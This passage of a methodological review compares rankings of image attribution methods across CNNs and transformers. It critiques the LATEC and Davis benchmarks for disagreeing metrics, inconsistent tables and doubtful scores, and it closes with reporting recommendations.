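LATEC also compares how much each method's rank changes between two CNNs with how much it changes between a CNN and a transformer. For most methods the changes are similar, so Klein and colleagues find no support for the idea that attribution methods behave fundamentally differently on transformers. This is the right comparison, but with 50 inputs per combination, sampling noise alone would change the ranks between any two networks, which makes a moderate effect of architecture hard to detect.

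### How often the metrics agree with each other

Changing the metric can reorder methods as much as changing the network can. Deletion and ROAD, the removal test that hides the outline of the removed area, are both meant to measure faithfulness. In LATEC's image results, Integrated Gradients ranks first of 17 methods by deletion but twelfth by ROAD, while Grad-CAM ranks twelfth by deletion and fourth by ROAD.

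Klein and colleagues tested, for each method, network and dataset, whether the ranks from metrics for the same criterion varied significantly less than random ranks would. They did in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, input times gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. For KernelSHAP they did in 89 per cent, mainly because most metrics ranked it near the bottom.

Even the 27 per cent overstates the agreement, because it includes the complexity metrics, which always agreed. Without them, the share for these four methods falls to between 12 and 15 per cent. The test used a significance level of 10 per cent, so random ranks would pass about one time in ten. But a failed test is weak evidence of real disagreement, because 6 or 11 ranks are too few to detect moderate agreement.

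The faithfulness metrics also disagree by similar amounts on all three of LATEC's image networks. On ResNet-50, a method's ranks across these metrics have an average standard deviation of 3.35 places, and the figures for the other two networks are 3.31 and 3.45. Random ranks among 14 methods would have a standard deviation of about 4.0, so the choice of metric matters on all three networks.

Part of the disagreement between metrics arises because a method can rank higher on a metric that alters the image in the same way the method does. Occlusion ranks third on a metric that, like occlusion, replaces whole regions of the image, but sixteenth on one that flips small groups of pixels. ROAD's rankings correlate negatively with those from deletion and pixel flipping, the kind of test ROAD was meant to improve.

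Several related metrics can also raise a method's overall ranking by favoring it together. Three of the six robustness metrics belong to one family, relative stability, and all three rank Expected Gradients first. On the other three it ranks ninth, seventh and sixth, and six methods have a better average across those three. Counting the family as a single metric leaves Expected Gradients in first place, but with a smaller lead.

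One response is to test the metrics before using them. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* does this for satellite and aerial images with a framework called MetaQuantus. Among other things, the framework disturbs the test conditions and checks whether a metric still ranks the explanation methods in the same order. This takes a lot of computation because both the explanations and the scoring have to be repeated.

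### The Davis results against their own tables

The main table in Kowsar and colleagues' paper ranks the methods overall on each model. Their supplement gives the scores and average ranks for every dataset, so readers can recalculate the overall ranking. The table here shows the published overall ranks beside the average of the supplement's ranks over all 11 datasets (10 for CLIP, without OrganSMNIST). Lower is better, and a middling method would average 6.

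| Method | ResNet-50, printed | ResNet-50, average | ViT-Base, printed | ViT-Base, average | CLIP, printed | CLIP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 5.73 | 11 | 6.36 | 7 | 7.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 6.64 | 1 | 5.08 | 2 | 4.68 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5.70 | 5 | 5.41 | 1 | 5.15 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 9 | 5.71 | 6 | 4.38 | 9 | 6.07 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 5.79 | 7 | 6.58 | 6 | 5.98 |
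| Random-direction Integrated Gradients | 11 | 6.61 | 12 | 7.05 | 12 | 7.08 |

None of the three headline winners comes first by these averages. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad leads on ViT-Base and Grad-CAM leads on CLIP, but ResNet-50 has no meaningful winner. If every metric ranked the methods at random, the averages would center on 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The standard deviation is only 0.34 on ResNet-50 but more than 0.8 on ViT-Base and CLIP, so the methods have a real ranking on those two models.

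The ImageNet figures also disagree. Grad-CAM on ViT-Base has an average rank of 2.17 in the main table but 3.33 in the text and the supplement, where it ties with Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. Recalculating the average rank from the supplement's scores also gives 3.33. Kowsar and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad on CLIP for natural images, but its average rank is 2.83 in the main table and 5.50 in the supplement. The main table must therefore use different scores or different rules.

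The text and the main table also disagree on a smaller point, which method ranks last on ViT-Base. In the text, it is SmoothGrad, at rank 11. In the table, random-direction Integrated Gradients is below SmoothGrad at rank 12, although there are only 11 methods, and no method is ranked second or third.

### Scores that probably measure nothing

Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which would make it perfectly stable. An error in the calculation, or maps with the same value everywhere, seems a more likely cause than the deterministic sliding window to which Kowsar and colleagues attribute the result. The window is just as deterministic on ViT-Base and CLIP, where the sensitivity is 0.467 and 0.494, and for ResNet-50 on one of the medical datasets, where it is 0.898. A fixed window also doesn't stop a map from changing, because the network's outputs change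 when the image does.

On TissueMNIST, occlusion and IG-IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, have identical insertion and deletion scores for ResNet-50, and both have zero sensitivity. Constant maps would also explain these results.

Other problems affect how much each metric counts:

- The two metrics that restore a blurred image, PIC and AIC, should differ, since PIC uses the model's confidence and AIC whether the prediction is correct. Their printed values are the same throughout the supplement, so one result gets two of the six votes. Counting it once breaks the ImageNet tie on ViT-Base in favour of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad.
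- Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has a PIC of 0.500 with no variation between images on nine of the ten medical datasets. This is the area under a straight line from 0 to 1, so the curve may have had no measured points between its ends. It hurts Grad-CAM most on the scans of organs, where several methods score above 0.6.
- Infidelity compares the size of the attribution scores with changes in the output, but Kowsar and colleagues first rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. That discards the size and the sign. It may be why infidelity hardly differs between methods, which they read as a finding about faithfulness.

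### ImageNet, one metric at a time

The supplement's ImageNet scores allow a simpler test, without the medical data or the averaging over metrics. The table gives the rank correlation between the orderings of the 11 methods on two models.

| Metric | ResNet-50 and ViT-Base | ViT-Base and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| PIC | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Deletion | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 0.10 |
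| Sensitivity | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The ranking of methods holds well across architectures for insertion and PIC, but hardly at all for sensitivity. Occlusion and IG-IDGI cause most of the sensitivity mismatch between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Occlusion's sensitivity score of zero is doubtful, and IG-IDGI is second most stable on ResNet-50 but second least stable on ViT-Base. Without these two methods, the correlation between the two models rises from 0.13 to 0.73. These results look much like LATEC's, with a stable order for most methods and a few large exceptions.

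The two benchmarks still disagree about Grad-CAM. It falls on the transformer in LATEC, from third place for faithfulness among CNNs to the middle, and rises on ViT-Base in the Davis benchmark. Several differences between the studies could produce this:

Only five methods appear in both LATEC's ranking and the Davis benchmark's. LATEC's ranking omits SmoothGrad because Klein and colleagues tested it only as an addition to five other methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. LATEC's results therefore could not have shown the Davis benchmark's most striking reversal, which involves SmoothGrad. Six of the 11 methods in the Davis benchmark are versions of Integrated Gradients, so a metric that favours this family can lower Grad-CAM's rank by six places.

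Grad-CAM ranks first by insertion on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base in the Davis benchmark but eleventh of 17 on images in LATEC. LATEC's appendix describes its insertion metric as a correlation between attribution scores and changes in the prediction, whereas insertion is usually measured as the area under a curve.

In the supplement's ImageNet results, Grad-CAM's rank changes little between models, from second on ResNet-50 to joint first on ViT-Base. Its average rank on the ten medical datasets changes more, from 6.85 on ResNet-50 to 5.25 on ViT-Base. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from the medical images, where the PIC scores for ResNet-50 are doubtful. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit photographs of compact objects better than images of diffuse disease. This is plausible, but they had no outlines of the diseased tissue to test it with.

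### The effect of the training objective

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the different rankings on ViT-Base and CLIP to training ViT-Base on labels and CLIP on captions. They argue that CLIP's features separate meanings across images and text rather than visual classes, so gradients are a poor guide to class evidence and occlusion works better. They present the same idea as an open question on their poster, which fits the evidence better.

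The two models differ in more than their training objective. On ImageNet, they also have different patch sizes and were trained on different images. The medical comparison is even less controlled. The supplement lists the label-trained model there as MedViT-Base, from a family of networks that mix convolutions with attention. CLIP was adapted to the medical images with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

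The change of network shows in the scores. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient only at ReLUs, and a standard ViT has none. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation therefore gets the same insertion, deletion and PIC scores as the plain gradient on both ViT-Base and CLIP, so the ranking includes nearly the same method twice. On the medical datasets, the two methods still get the same scores on CLIP but differ on "ViT-Base", as expected if that network has ReLUs.

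It is also unclear what the CLIP maps explain. Kowsar and colleagues removed the text encoder and did no further training for ImageNet, but they don't say how they turned the image encoder's output into a class score. If they used captions, the wording could change the maps.

The available results don't suggest that the training objective has a large effect. On ImageNet, the ranking of methods by insertion is almost identical for ViT-Base and CLIP. Gairola and colleagues also found that the classifier's loss mattered much more than the rest of the training. A clean test would be to train one architecture on the same images with both objectives, then attach the same kind of classifier.

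### More architectures and a reversal among networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested a wider range of transformers in August 2026 and concluded, in agreement with the Davis benchmark, that rankings from CNNs do not reliably transfer. Class activation methods did best on CNNs and most vision transformers when a bounding box defined the object, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which replace the softmax with a formula that needs less computation. Attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution scores with the effect of replacing random sets of pixels, barely distinguished between the methods.

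Seven of the eight networks are transformer variants, so the ranking "on CNNs" comes from ResNet-50 alone. Without a second CNN, there is no way to tell how much the ranking varies between CNNs. Rollout and AttnLRP also can't be compared across the transformers, because they are defined for ViT-B/16 but not for the other six.

Nishankar and colleagues warn that the high bounding-box scores for class activation maps largely reflect a saturated metric, since a test with exact outlines did not confirm them. Blank maps may also inflate the scores on ViT-B/16. The researchers compute Grad-CAM from the patch tokens of the final block, which gives blank maps if they use the block's output. Their toolkit, Quantus, has a tie rule that would count a blank map as a hit on every image.

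*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) ranks networks instead of methods. It compares three CNNs that all reach an AUC above 99 per cent and scores the stability of their explanation maps by overlap. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 scores 0.777, DenseNet201 0.699 and ResNet50V2 0.519. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scores 0.690 and InceptionV3 about 0.64, so the top two swap places. The paper calls this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 is last both times, at 0.383 with Grad-CAM++. Two closely related methods can still produce different stability rankings of the same networks, even when none of the networks is a transformer.

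Evidence on language models is narrower. The propagation rules that Achtibat and colleagues compared kept the same order on LLaMa 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5, but the rules were variants of a single method, and LLaMa 2 was tested differently from the other two models.

A method can rank first on two networks even if its maps for the same image differ, marking the cow on one network and the grass on the other. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, notes that some researchers test an explanation by checking it against other models trained on the same data. The review doubts that explanations should always agree, because different architectures may learn different but equally valid reasons for a prediction.

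### What a cross-architecture comparison needs to report

A benchmark report should at least give the ranking for each network and each metric before any averaging. Without these rankings, a reader can't distinguish a method that is always mediocre from one that is excellent on CNNs and useless on transformers. The report should also state whether averaging came before or after ranking, how ties were treated, and which metrics are closely related. If some methods apply only to transformers, it should add a separate ranking of the methods that apply to every architecture tested.

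A report comparing methods across architectures should describe each model exactly, including the source of the weights, the patch size, the training data and any fine-tuning. The name "ViT-Base" is not enough if it refers to one network for photographs and another for medical images. For each method, the report should give the target layer, the propagation rules, the treatment of negative values and the output being explained, and mark every setting that changes between architectures. Researchers should count blank and constant maps before scoring them, since some metrics give them good scores.

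The last requirement is a measure of how much rankings ordinarily vary. A change in ranking between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is weak evidence of an effect of architecture if the ranking changes as much between two training runs of ResNet-50, or between ResNet-50 and another CNN. LATEC partly provides this measure by comparing two CNNs, but neither LATEC nor the Davis benchmark retrains the same network to measure how much the ranks vary by chance.
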